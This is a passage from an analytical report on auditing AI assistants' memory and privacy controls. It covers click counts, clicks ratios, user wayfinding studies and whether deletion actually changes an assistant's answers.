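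This lets anyone with an interest in the result influence it. A company could define success as using the switch, and a critic could define it as complete removal, even for a user who only wanted to stop hearing about dentistry. The best protection is to derive the endpoint from a stated wish, write it down before anyone tries the controls, and report the other endpoints alongside it. If the auditor chooses the endpoint after seeing the menu, the task tends to become pressing whatever button exists, and nearly every control passes.

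An endpoint must also specify when to check. OpenAI says that deletions and updates can take time to take effect, and that when a user turns off Reference chat history, it schedules what ChatGPT had remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. A check one minute later could wrongly find a fault. A quick check of Microsoft 365 Copilot could wrongly find success, because the memories disappear at first but return if the user turns the setting back on the next week. The auditor could require the job to be absent after a day and again after 30 days, with the settings unchanged in between, and separately test turning memory back on.

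Even an endpoint that the user can see in the settings captures only what the assistant displays. After Ellis edited Gemini's summary to remove the fact that she had two cats, Gemini could no longer say how many she had, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats.

### Preferences with no control

An auditor who starts with the settings menu and tests each item will cover the existing controls thoroughly, but will miss anything the assistant has learned that no control covers, because there are no steps to count. Suppose an assistant holds ten kinds of information about its users and offers good controls for six. An audit of the menu might give it an average of nine out of ten, because the average leaves out the other four kinds.

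Several such gaps exist in current products. The clearest concerns model weights, since users can refuse future training but cannot inspect or edit what a model has already learned. ChatGPT's "Sources" feature shows users what personal context contributed to an answer, but it may not show every factor. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is turned off. This last gap may well be justified, but an auditor has to record it before anyone can judge whether it is.

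People who use an assistant through an employer or school can have fewer controls than they have at home. Google tells users with such accounts that they cannot delete chats (*Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*). Microsoft says that when an administrator disables personalisation in Microsoft 365 Copilot, employees still see the memory settings but cannot turn them on. If an organisation's owner turns off memory in Claude, Anthropic keeps the existing entries, and employees cannot view or delete them in the settings until the owner turns memory on again. An auditor who saw only that memory was off might mistake this for the most private arrangement available.

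Companies add some missing controls within months. On 28 August, TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reported that users could not keep memory on in ordinary chats but off in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing Claude longer tasks. By late November, Anthropic listed a switch that turns memory off for a single Cowork task. The switch only partly fills the gap because users have to remember to use it before each task begins.

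The auditor needs a method that catches missing controls as well as buried ones, because both leave the user with the same unwanted memory, even though a missing control isn't sludge in Sunstein's sense. One way is to list the six places where an assistant can hold information and the five things a user might want to do in each: view, correct, delete, switch off and reset. That gives 30 combinations for each type of account. The auditor looks for a route for each combination and writes "none" if there isn't one, instead of leaving it out. Some of the missing controls won't matter, since hardly anybody needs to correct an old chat, but listing them lets readers judge that for themselves.

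The grid still depends on knowing what the assistant stores. Company help pages describe some of this, and users' own records can show more. Dash and colleagues found their 2,050 entries in data that participants had requested from OpenAI, without opening anyone's settings page. Anthropic also includes memory in the data that Claude users can export. An auditor can compare such a file with what the settings display and mark anything found only in the file as a possible missing control. The comparison will not reveal information that the company leaves out of both.

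## Counting the steps on the shortest route

After choosing a control and an endpoint, the auditor counts the steps on the expert route, the shortest path to the endpoint for someone who already knows where the control is. In the golf example, that person opens "Context sources" without trying "Privacy" or "Data" first. The count is a minimum, because users who have to search will take more steps.

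### Recording a route that others can repeat

*Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied privacy and safety settings for teenagers on four social media apps, and its recording method would suit an audit of an assistant's settings well. Two researchers created accounts with birth dates that made the user under 18, so they saw the settings a teenager would see. They began each task at the app's home screen, took a screenshot of every stage and arranged the screenshots in order. They noted the smallest number of clicks needed, any scrolling, and any other routes or prompts along the way. They also recorded the version of each app and of the phone's operating system.

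Their rules define what to count, including some that they wrote for later tests with teenagers:

| What happens | How to record it |
|---|---|
| A tap opens a menu, flips a switch, selects an option or confirms a choice | One click |
| A tap on "back" leads to a different full page | One click |
| The user types a character, or touches the screen and nothing visible happens | No click |
| A swipe moves the page | One scroll, counted separately |
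| A new full page opens | One screen |
| A box in the centre demands a response | One popup |
| A panel covers part of the page | One layover |
| A brief message appears and needs no response | Nothing |

Typing adds no clicks under these rules, so the count can miss real effort. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), a study of how people join and cancel subscriptions in several countries, found that The Daily Wire, an American news site, made departing subscribers answer three survey questions and type "CONFIRM". An auditor should therefore record typing separately.

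For example, Anthropic tells users who want to reset Claude's memory to open Settings, select Memory, click the memory switch, choose to reset instead of pause, and confirm, for a total of five clicks. The true number may be higher because opening Settings can take more than one click, so the auditor has to follow the steps on a real device instead of counting them from the help page.

The version matters because the same product can have several routes. Microsoft tells users of the older Copilot phone app to open the menu, then select the profile icon, "Memory" and "Personalization and memory", which takes at least four taps. In the app released in August 2026, turning off saved memories takes three: Settings, Personalization and the switch. The new route is shorter, but the word "memory" no longer appears in the list of settings, so a user looking for it has to guess that the control is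 under Personalization.

The auditor also needs a clean account. Mills and colleagues used a throwaway email address, cleared the browser's history, cookies and cache, and blocked advertisements and tracking cookies so that earlier browsing would not affect what they saw. An assistant account needs the same isolation, but it should hold the memories listed in the task's starting state, because how many there are can change the number of steps.

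According to Google's instructions, users delete information they asked Gemini to save by opening "Settings & help" and then "Personal context", and clicking "More" and "Delete" beside each entry. Deleting n entries therefore takes 2 + 2n clicks, or four clicks for one entry and 102 for fifty. Clearing Copilot's memories with its "Delete all memories" button takes four clicks however many entries there are. An auditor who tested both products with a single memory would report that they were equally easy to clear.

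### Comparing the way in with the way out

A count of nine clicks is hard to judge without a comparison. Mills and colleagues use a clicks ratio, the number of clicks to join a service divided by the number to leave it, to test what they call the "equal clicks principle", that a service should be as easy to leave as to join.

Their article was one of the first to combine a sludge audit with the study of dark patterns. One of them opened and deleted accounts on 14 services in October and November 2022, using a desktop computer in the UK. A different researcher repeated the audit in May and June 2023, but could not verify a throwaway account for Amazon Prime. These are their counts:

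| Service | Join, 2022 | Delete, 2022 | Ratio, 2022 | Join, 2023 | Delete, 2023 | Ratio, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5 | 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 24 | 0.21 |
| Instagram | 5 | 14 | 0.36 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Twitter | 17 | 8 | 2.13 | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Reddit | 8 | 5 | 1.60 | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| TikTok | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 9 | 7 | 1.29 |
| LinkedIn | 15 | 7 | 2.14 | 15 | 6 | 2.50 |
| Amazon | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |
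| Amazon Prime | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| eBay | 3 | 11 | 0.27 | 3 | 11 | 0.27 |
| Netflix | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Twitch | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Spotify | 4 | 19 | 0.21 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Trading212 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| eToro | 5 | 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

In the first audit, eight of the 14 services took more clicks to leave than to join. The share for websites in general may well be lower, because the team chose services with a reputation for dark patterns.

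A company can improve its ratio by making it harder to join, without making it easier to leave. LinkedIn scores above two largely because it asks new members for employment details. eBay scores badly partly because it lets people open an account with very few details and asks for the rest later, for instance when they try to delete the account.

The ratio also treats every click as equal. Amazon Prime took only six clicks to leave, but its cancellation pages dwelt on what the customer would lose and offered many chances to turn back. To describe such differences, Mills and colleagues sort the obstacles on a route into four components:

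- A detour delays or distracts the user, like an offer of extra products at an online checkout.
- A roundabout tires users out or sends them back where they started, like a chain of pages that returns them to the homepage.
- A shortcut offers relief from the friction at a price, like an "Accept all" button beside a long list of cookie choices.
- A forced action, as in other accounts of dark patterns, is a demand that the user can't avoid.

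These categories need firmer definitions before two auditors could apply them the same way. The article calls a long series of "are you sure?" checks a detour in one place and a roundabout in another.

The team then drew "pathway plots" for Facebook, Spotify and eToro, an online trading service. Each plot shows the steps to join and to leave, and marks where the four components occur. In the first audit, Facebook and eToro each took five clicks to join and nine to leave, but their plots show different problems. Facebook steered people towards deactivating their account, which they could reverse at any time, instead of deleting it. eToro repeatedly demanded feedback on why people were leaving.

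A plot of Claude's settings would show a choice like Facebook's, between pausing memory and resetting it. Pausing takes one fewer click and keeps all the memories. It suits a user who wants a week without personalisation but not one who wants the memories deleted, so the auditor has to decide on the endpoint before labelling the option.

### Two auditors, two counts

The number of clicks needed to delete an account differed between the two audits for eight of the 13 services that both auditors tested. Deleting a Spotify account took 19 clicks in the first audit and nine in the second. Facebook's count rose from nine to 24, and it replaced Spotify as the worst performer. The counts for joining differed by no more than two clicks for any service.

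Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each auditor searched. Mills and colleagues let each auditor choose what to record because they wanted to approximate a newcomer's experience. Both auditors got stuck in roundabouts and escaped by experimenting or looking for help elsewhere on the web. The first auditor met at least four roundabouts at Spotify. Figures such as 19 and 24 therefore include one auditor's wrong turns as well as the length of the route.

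Facebook may also have changed its menus in the seven months between the audits. Dated screenshots, unlike step counts alone, can show whether a difference in the counts came from a redesign or from an auditor's wrong turn.

To measure an expert route, the auditor should repeat the task until they can find no shorter route, and report the first attempt separately. A second auditor should search independently, because the first may have missed a shorter route. If both follow the same shortest route on the same version, under the same rules, their counts should be identical.

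The ratios were still good enough for a rough sorting, because each of the 13 services scored either below one in both audits or at least one in both. A regulator could have used either auditor's results to decide which services to examine first, but the choice of auditor would have changed the ranking and which company was fined as the worst.

### Putting a cap on the clicks

Under the equal clicks principle, Twitter could have demanded 17 clicks from anybody leaving and still passed. Mills and colleagues propose an alternative, the "capped sigmoid principle", named after an S-shaped curve:

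y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the number of clicks to join and y is the number allowed for leaving. The allowance follows the curve until it equals the number of clicks to join. Before that point, leaving must take fewer clicks than joining. After it, the allowance stays level, so a longer sign-up does not justify a longer exit.

The printed formula never allows more than one click, so it has to be scaled up for real services. One way is to set a cap of C clicks. If a service takes x clicks to join, it may then take up to y = 2C / (1 + e^(C − x)) clicks to leave when x is below C, and C clicks otherwise. With a cap of five, a service that takes four clicks to join may take 2.7 to leave, and one that takes 17 to join may take five. Twitter, which takes eight clicks to leave, would fail. Mills and colleagues, whose own curve allows more clicks, judged that Twitter was easier to leave than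 it needed to be. The result depends on the cap, which somebody has to choose on other grounds.

The curve also allows almost no clicks for leaving when a service is very easy to join. Mills and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every service takes at least one click to join and one to leave. But a memory feature often takes no clicks to turn on.

### When joining takes no clicks

Users of most assistants never switch memory on. *FORGETMENOT* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika as having memory on by default, with Mistral's assistant as the exception. Mills and colleagues did not audit assistants, so applying their ratio to memory is an extension of their work and not one of their findings. If entering takes no clicks and leaving takes B clicks, then:

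clicks ratio = 0 ÷ B = 0

When the company has already turned a setting on, joining takes no steps, so the ratio of steps to join to steps to leave is zero whether leaving takes two clicks or 40. The zero shows only that the company made the choice for the user, which the auditor already knew. An assistant with one clearly labelled switch gets the same score as one that hides the switch behind many menus, and a redesign that removed 38 clicks would not change the score. Inverting the ratio doesn't help, because that means dividing by zero.

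The clicks for creating an account should not count as entry steps, because people create an account to use the assistant and would have to do so even if it had no memory. Counting them would also let a company improve the score of its memory controls by adding questions to its sign-up form.

The ratio works for features that users switch on themselves. One example is Personal Intelligence, as Google described it in its March 2026 instructions. Eligible users saw a card inviting them to connect their Google apps to Gemini, and could accept with two taps, "Get started" and "Connect all". To disconnect everything on a phone, they tapped their profile picture, Personal Intelligence and Connected Apps, then switched off four groups of apps one by one. That makes seven taps and a ratio of 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29, not counting any further on-screen instructions.

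For memory that is on by default, an auditor needs another measure. The auditor could replace the clicks for joining with the clicks needed to switch the feature back on. Claude's memory takes three clicks to switch on again (Settings, Memory and the switch) and five to reset, so the ratio is 0.60. But both routes pass through the same menus. If Anthropic moved the Memory page 20 clicks deeper, the ratio would rise to 23 ÷ 25, or 0.92, and the control would appear to have improved.

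An auditor could also compare the control with a setting that the company brings to the user's attention. The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, a notice in the chat lets the user allow Claude to save such topics in future. If accepting takes one click, the ratio for resetting memory is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. This ratio falls when the control moves deeper, as it should, and it shows how easy the company can make a setting to reach when it wants to. But the result depends on which setting the auditor picks, and a critic could always pick the easiest. A notice that appears once also differs in kind from a permanent menu.

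The simplest measure is the number of clicks itself. The following table applies all four to the same task, resetting Claude's memory:

| Measure | With the route in Anthropic's instructions | If the Memory page were 20 clicks deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Original clicks ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks to switch memory back on ÷ clicks to reset it | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Clicks to accept the notice ÷ clicks to reset memory | 0.20 | 0.04 |
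| Clicks to reset memory | 5 | 25 |

A step count does not by itself show how many steps are too many. *Unveiling Usability Challenges in Web Privacy Controls* (Ye, 2025) reports that the fitness company Fitbit put its privacy settings five clicks away, and calls this a potential barrier. Counts can be compared only if they end at the same point. Resetting Claude's memory also takes five clicks, but that count includes completing the task, while Fitbit's covers only reaching the settings.

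When a task ends at the same point in every product, competitors' click counts can serve as the missing standard. Dong and colleagues found that setting the same daily screen-time limit took at least four clicks on YouTube, five on Instagram and eight on TikTok. TikTok would find it hard to argue that the task needs twice as many clicks as on YouTube. An auditor of assistants could report each product's absolute count beside its competitors', and keep the clicks ratio for features that users have to switch on. This comparison would miss a control that every company buried equally deep.

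An absolute count should also include steps that users have to repeat. According to Google's instructions, users can turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat with two taps, but it is on again by default in the next one. A user who starts ten chats a day and wants none of them personalised in this way would need 20 taps a day, so disconnecting the apps permanently takes less effort in the long run.

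### Asking the assistant to forget

The shortest route may bypass the menus, since users can also ask ChatGPT and Claude to forget something. Under Dong and colleagues' rules, typing the request adds no clicks, so the task takes one click, on the send button.

If the auditor accepts asking the assistant in conversation as the expert route, every assistant that accepts such requests gets a nearly perfect step count, however bad its settings page is. The ratio of steps to delete a memory to steps to create it looks just as good when the user asked for the memory, since "remember that I'm vegetarian" and "forget that I'm vegetarian" each take one message. The auditor should report the conversational route and the menu route separately.

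*Staying at the Roach Motel* reports that cancelling a subscription to Bloomberg, the financial news company, took ten clicks and included an exchange with a chatbot that handled only a narrow range of subjects. Such a chatbot is not much harder to map than a menu. But an AI assistant accepts any wording and may respond differently to the same words on different days, so no single conversation can represent the route.

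One solution is to test a range of wordings. Before the audit, people who have not read the help pages write down how they would ask the assistant to forget the old job. Some will write "delete my old job from your memory", and others "I don't work there any more" or "stop bringing up dentistry". The auditor sends each request several times, each time in a fresh chat, and records the number of messages, any follow-up questions and whether the account reaches the endpoint. After each success, the auditor has to restore the deleted memory, or the next request will have nothing to remove.

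The auditor can then report a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose 14 of 20 wordings reach the endpoint after one message, four after two messages, and two never do. The successful wordings average about 1.2 messages, which looks excellent but leaves out the two failures, so the report should also give the 10% failure rate.

The conversational route is also not visible in the interface. Users may come across a memory page while looking for another setting, but nothing in an empty chat box shows that asking the assistant to forget something will work.

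### Short routes that nobody takes

Click counts are a good measure of added steps. If a company inserts a survey before the delete button, or splits one switch into four, the count goes up, and anyone with the same version of the app can check it. If a feature is off until the user turns it on, counting can also show whether turning it off takes more taps than turning it on, such as seven instead of two. An auditor can do this counting in an afternoon, without recruiting participants or asking the company for data.

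But some of the shortest routes are of little use to the people who need them. Claude users can start an incognito chat, which adds nothing to its memory, by clicking a ghost icon. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, point out that people have to choose such a mode when they start the conversation. Somebody who realises halfway through that they have said too much has to delete the resulting memory instead. They first have to find out what the assistant has remembered, and reading through a long list of entries may take a lot of work but no clicks.

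An expert's main advantage over other users is knowing the route. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), people completed tasks with a chatbot whose memory and training controls were accessible from the profile icon, as they are in ChatGPT. None of them looked for those controls while using the ordinary interface. An expert would have needed few clicks to reach the controls from that icon, and the count would have been the same if every participant had taken that route.

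## Testing whether ordinary users find the control

To learn whether people can find a control, an auditor has to watch people who don't already know where it is. Dong and colleagues did this for social media settings, using what they call a wayfinding audit. Their expert counts were one half of the audit. In the other half, ordinary users attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare their routes with the expert's and check the state of the account after each attempt. The researchers also mark the dark patterns along the expert's route, which helps explain where users go wrong. They describe the method as preliminary, but it comes closest to what an audit of assistant settings needs.

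### Eleven teenagers and 88 attempts

Eleven teenagers aged 14 to 17 joined video calls in November 2025 and shared their phone screens. Each worked on two platforms they used regularly, chosen from TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. The researchers supplied the accounts and drew the tasks from a list of six: set a screen-time limit, make the account private, manage notifications, report content, download the account's data and delete the account. The teenagers described what they were looking for as they worked.

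The researcher helped only if a teenager asked for a hint or got stuck. For each attempt, the team recorded clicks, screens and scrolling, and whether the teenager finished alone, finished with help or did not finish. They also rated how much the teenager struggled, from "none" to "high". They kept this rating separate from the click count because a long route takes little effort if it is clear, and somebody who keeps picking the wrong option can fail to complete even a short one.

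Of the 88 attempts, 73 succeeded without help, 13 succeeded after a hint and two failed. The success rate is therefore 83%, or 98% if attempts that needed a hint also count as successes. In one of the two failures, the teenager opened the right menu on Instagram, but it had no option to report the post.

The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. All 12 attempts to make an account private succeeded without help, but only two of the six attempts to delete an Instagram account did. These six tasks show the range:

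| Task | Expert's clicks | Teenagers' average | Range | Finished without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a TikTok account | 5 | 10.6 | 9–12 | 7 of 7 |
| Delete an Instagram account | 13 | 19.7 | 14–34 | 2 of 6 |
| Set a YouTube screen-time limit | 4 | 13.0 | 6–21 | 2 of 4 |
| Report content on Snapchat | 5 | 11.3 | 5–24 | 2 of 3 |
| Report content on TikTok | 6 | 7.2 | 4–11 | 4 of 6 |
| Manage Instagram notifications | 83 | 4.6 | 2–7 | 5 of 5 |

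### Long routes and unrecognisable ones

Deleting a TikTok account and reporting content on Snapchat each took the expert five clicks and the teenagers an average of about 11, but the reasons for the extra clicks differed. On TikTok, every teenager took between 9 and 12 clicks. Dong and colleagues infer that they all followed much the same route, longer than the expert's, and that searching added few clicks. Designers can fix a route like this by removing steps.

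On Snapchat, two teenagers needed five clicks each and the third needed 24. The third had searched the friends list instead of opening the menu on the content. Removing a step would hardly have helped, because the third teenager didn't recognise where to start. A wide spread in click counts suggests that some people recognise the route and others don't, so the remedy is a clearer label or a more obvious entry point.

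This is a useful way to read the numbers, but it needs more people than the study had. The wide spread on Snapchat comes from one teenager. A narrow spread well above the expert's count could also mean that the expert counted too few steps. If nobody comes close to the expert's count, the auditor should check the expert route again.

Labels caused much of the searching. The researchers asked participants to find a "screen time" limit, but YouTube calls its control "Remind me to take a break". One teenager searched the privacy settings and needed help, then pointed out that the wording of the task had been misleading. Another had deleted an Instagram account before but could not find the option again.

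Several teenagers tried to reuse a route they had just learned on another platform, which worked only when the two platforms were similar. People who switch between AI assistants could have the same trouble and look for the wrong word, because ChatGPT and Copilot put memory under "Personalization", while Claude has a separate "Memory" page.

### When a low click count is misleading

Helping participants during a test can make a difficult control look easy. The teenager who used the most clicks to delete an Instagram account (34) did it without help. Two others used only 15, close to the expert's 13, but one of them needed step-by-step guidance and the other had logged out by mistake before the researcher stepped in. Hints shorten the search, so they lower the click count for the people who were lost. An auditor should therefore report clicks separately for attempts with and without help.

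Reporting content on TikTok is a similar case. The teenagers averaged only 1.2 more clicks than the expert, yet two of the six needed help. One searched the settings because they did not know that a long press on the video, which counts as a single click, would open the right menu.

The Instagram notification settings gave the most misleading result. The expert needed 83 clicks to turn everything off, while the teenagers averaged 4.6 without having found a shortcut. One opened the page and changed nothing, saying "I usually don't touch it". Another used a temporary pause, which would silence notifications for a few hours at school. Under the study's rules, all 17 notification attempts across the four platforms counted as complete, with little struggle.

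The researchers asked these teenagers to set notifications however they liked, so a teenager who was happy with the defaults had not failed. But if the teenagers wanted lasting quiet, most of them failed, and the click count makes that failure look like efficiency. Dong and colleagues accept that the gap on this task does not measure efficiency. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the endpoint in advance, averaging clicks only over the attempts that reach it, and counting the rest as failures.

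The same thing could easily happen with an assistant. A user who wants ChatGPT to delete an old job from its memory might choose "Don't mention this again", which is quick but doesn't delete the source. Without an endpoint, that attempt would score among the best in the test.

### How far to trust the numbers

Testing eleven teenagers can reveal problems, but the sample is too small to estimate how common those problems are. Two successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 4% to 78%. If 20 of 60 people had succeeded, the range would be about 22% to 47%. Dong and colleagues make no statistical claims about differences between platforms, and their figures are not a sound basis for ranking companies.

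The sessions probably also made the controls look easier to reach than they are in daily life. Each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, sometimes already inside the settings. One teenager made a TikTok account private in two clicks, while the expert, who started from the home screen, had needed four. The teenagers also learned from one task to the next, and a researcher on the call would help if they got stuck. Some of those who needed a hint would have given up at home.

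AI assistants also differ from the social media apps in this study. Users can't see whether an assistant has stopped relying on a fact, whereas a teenager can see that an account has become private. Users can also ask an assistant to change its own memory, and the apps in the study had no equivalent. The method could still work for assistants if the auditor starts every attempt from a new chat, records requests typed in the chat as well as clicks, and checks the stored memories afterwards.

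### Giving people a complaint instead of a setting's name

Participants who are told to find a setting already know that it exists, which is the biggest weakness of this kind of test. One teenager in the study downloaded their Snapchat data in three clicks, without help, and then said "I didn't even know this was a thing". This counts as an easy success, though the teenager would probably not have used the control without the researcher's request. The study counted an attempt only from when the teenager first touched the phone to pursue the goal, so its measures leave out people who never look for a control.

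Earlier research on website privacy offers a partial solution. Habib, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites*, first measured how common privacy controls were. Among the sites where each choice applied, 89% let people opt out of marketing emails, 89% let them opt out of targeted advertising and 74% let them delete data. The shortest routes took three to five actions on average, not counting the final "save". The longest, a deletion form at the *New York Times*, took 38.

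Those averages suggest that users could reach most of the controls. But the researchers also found usability problems on 71 of the sites, including broken links and opt-outs that did not exist. No phrase was common to the headings of more than 20 of the 147 privacy policies, so learning where one site put its controls did little to help users find them on another. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell from inspecting the websites how well people would cope with them.

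The following year, Habib, Pearman and colleagues (2020), in *It's a scavenger hunt*, watched 24 people try to use such controls on nine websites. The researchers described a situation instead of naming a setting. For example, they told participants that they had just received a website's tenth email of the day and wanted the emails to stop. Participants could try whatever they would at home. The researchers gave a hint if someone didn't know what to do next or had not finished after eight minutes.

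Almost all the participants needed help finding the control. They also took far more actions than the shortest route required, counting clicks, scrolls, form fields and the like:

| Where the control was | Shortest route | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|
| Account settings | 9 | 26.1 |
| A link in the privacy policy | 22.3 | 37.5 |
| Written instructions in the privacy policy | 9.3 | 57.6 |

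People needed more than twice as many actions to follow written instructions, which were often vague, as to use account settings. An expert counting the actions on the shortest route would have rated the two as almost equally easy. This is some of the clearest evidence that the length of the shortest route does not predict how hard a control is to use.

Describing a situation to participants also showed where they look first. Most who wanted to stop marketing emails went to the unsubscribe link in an email, even though the researchers were studying controls elsewhere. Habib and colleagues suggest that people learned to expect that link because US law requires companies to offer a clear opt-out. All four participants assigned to one site clicked "subscribe", hoping to find a way to unsubscribe. No comparable habit exists yet for AI assistants, so a test should record the first thing each person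 tries.

### A version for assistants

An auditor testing whether people can remove an old job from an assistant's memory could give them this complaint: "The assistant keeps suggesting courses for dental nurses. You left that job in the spring. Do whatever you would normally do." The complaint doesn't mention memory, settings or deletion. Some people would correct the assistant in the chat, some would open the settings and some would ignore the suggestion. The auditor would let them stop whenever they normally would, and count those who do nothing as not reaching the endpoint.

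Asking people beforehand what they know can spoil the test. If they are asked "Did you know that this assistant has a memory page?", they learn that it has one. Even general questions can influence what people think about, and one participant in Habib and colleagues' study said that the opening interview had made them think about privacy. It is safer to begin with an open question, such as "What could you do if an assistant kept using an old fact about you?", then set the task, and ask about the memory page only at the end.

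The auditor can then give hints in a fixed order to find out what was stopping people. Suppose that 40 people try the task, with these invented results:

| What the participant has been told so far | Total who have reached the endpoint |
|---|---|
| Only the complaint | 9 (23%) |
| A control for this exists | 22 (55%) |
| It is under "Personalization" | 34 (85%) |
| Exactly which page it is on | 38 (95%) |

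Thirteen people succeeded once they learned that a control exists, so their obstacle was not knowing about it. Another 12 needed to know where to look, and four more needed to be told the page. The last two could not operate the control even after reaching it. A test that began by naming the setting would start at roughly the second row and give a success rate of 55%, more than double the share who succeed on their own. The later figures may be slightly too high, because by then people have ruled out several wrong places. Giving each hint to a separate group would avoid this but would need more participants.

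Even a complaint implies that something can be done about it, so an auditor also has to ask about real experiences to learn how many people never try. Xu and colleagues interviewed people who had wanted an AI system to forget something, and asked each to describe one such occasion. An auditor could add "What did you do next?" and accept "nothing" as an answer. People may misremember what they did, but the answers would at least include those who gave up without touching a setting.

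The auditor also has to choose between a prepared account and the participant's own. A prepared account lets the auditor control what the assistant remembers, but the participant has no personal reason to care about it. Participants do care about their own accounts, but sharing the screen may expose private information. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that only 33% of ChatGPT users with saved memories agreed to share them with the researchers. A payment of 40 cents raised the share from 21% to 44%. The most practical design is probably to watch people use a prepared account, then ask them to try the same thing privately on their own and report whether they succeeded.

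### What people know about an assistant's memory

Several studies suggest that users' lack of awareness is a serious problem for AI assistants. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed people about memory that retrieves stored information when it seems relevant (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Participants said they did not understand how it worked. One was unsure whether a memory function existed, and another, an AI researcher, had never used it.

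In a field study in April and May 2025, Wang and colleagues guided 400 ChatGPT users in the United States to the page that listed their saved memories and asked whether they had known about the feature. They found that 68% had not. Even among the 238 who had saved memories, 55% had not known. In a parallel group of 400 Gemini users, 67% had not known that Gemini could personalise its answers using their search history.

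These figures may be out of date, because both companies have since changed and heavily promoted their memory features. But the participants came from an online research platform and were probably more comfortable with technology than most people, so awareness in the general population at the time may have been even lower.

Users also have few occasions to learn about the feature, because assistants save most memories without a direct request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly asked for fewer than 5% of them. Dash and colleagues found a similar share, 4%, in a smaller set.

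None of these studies measures whether people can find a memory control. Wang and colleagues gave participants step-by-step directions with screenshots, so their figures describe awareness only. Xu and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a conversation contained information they would prefer the AI not to keep, but they measured mental effort, understanding and trust, not whether people could find the control in a commercial assistant. The chatbot privacy study in which nobody looked for the controls comes closer, but its participants were busy with other tasks and had no complaint to resolve. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given users of a commercial assistant a reason to change its memory and then counted how many found the control.

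One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that users would have difficulty finding the control. At the end of the session, 26% of the ChatGPT users asked for instructions on turning personalisation off, even though they had been on the page with the switch earlier in the session. Some may only have been curious, but asking took extra time and earned them nothing.

### What low usage means

Companies know how many people use each setting, and it is tempting to treat a rarely used control as a buried one. But people may also leave a control alone because they are content. The number of users who change a setting depends on two things:

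share who make the change = share who want it × share of those who succeed

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users have ever deleted a memory. If only 2% wanted to, everyone who wanted to succeeded. If 20% wanted to, nine out of ten of them failed. An auditor therefore can't interpret the usage figure without a separate estimate of how many users wanted to delete a memory.

Dong and colleagues cite testimony by witnesses from Meta, Instagram's owner, that very few teenagers used protective features such as screen-time limits. Yet in the study, all six teenagers who tried to set a limit on Instagram succeeded without help. The low usage therefore probably has less to do with the menus than with teenagers not knowing about the features or not wanting them. One of the six had thought only YouTube offered such a limit.

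Wang and colleagues provide a rough estimate of demand for deleting an assistant's saved memories. After ChatGPT users with saved memories reviewed them, 23% said they planned to remove something, 36% said they might and 42% did not want to. One user reported that everything ChatGPT had saved about them was false, including their name. The question mentioned privacy as a possible reason, which may have encouraged people to say yes, and some who planned to delete something may not do it.

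Still, the two findings together support an estimate that counting clicks could not. If the people who wanted to remove something were no better informed than other users with saved memories, 55% of them had not known that the feature existed, so at most 45% could have reached the page on their own before the study, however short the route was. This is only an estimate because the researchers do not report awareness separately for this group.

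Demand also depends on when the auditor asks. Before the study, someone who had never heard of the memory page may not have wanted to change it. Immediately after seeing it, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would use the memory feature. After asking ChatGPT 13 questions and reading the answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The final question probably exaggerated the change, since two of its three answers applied only to users who wanted to turn the feature off. An auditor should report separately how many people already want a change and how many want one after seeing what the assistant has stored.

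Which change users want also matters. In *Before Bringing It Up*, one user of AI companions reported unwelcome uses of memory every three or four days and wanted the companion to ask before using what it remembered. Another wanted to mark information as outdated or incorrect. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, wanted to block some memories temporarily and restore them later. Any of these people might not use a "delete" button, and that would not mean they were satisfied.

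High usage can also mislead. If many people reset an assistant's whole memory, the reset button is evidently easy to find, but they may be resetting everything because they could not find a way to delete a single fact.

A company could run an experiment to test whether few users delete memories because they can't find the control or because they are content with what is stored. It would show a randomly chosen group of users a link to their memory page, then compare the share who deleted something with the share among other users. If the share was 15% in the group shown the link and 2% among the others, contentment could not explain most of the original low usage. The link might prompt some deletions that users had not wanted before, so the company should also ask those who deleted something whether they had noticed a problem before seeing the link.

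Outside auditors can't run this experiment, but they can search donated chat records, like those from Dash and colleagues' participants, for signs that users want a change. A user who tells an assistant three times that they no longer work as a dental nurse clearly wants a change, even if they have never opened the settings.

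## Checking that the control changes the assistant

A user can find the right control, complete every step, see confirmation that the assistant has deleted a memory, and still get answers shaped by it. Friction measures stop at that confirmation, which shows only that the company's software accepted the request. An auditor also has to test for residual influence, any effect that deleted or switched-off information still has on the assistant's answers.

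### Buttons that were easy to press

Video sites had this problem before AI assistants did. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube recommendations with 22,722 volunteers. For most of them, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined which of four kinds of feedback the button sent to YouTube. YouTube's own controls send the same four kinds. In a placebo group, the button did nothing.

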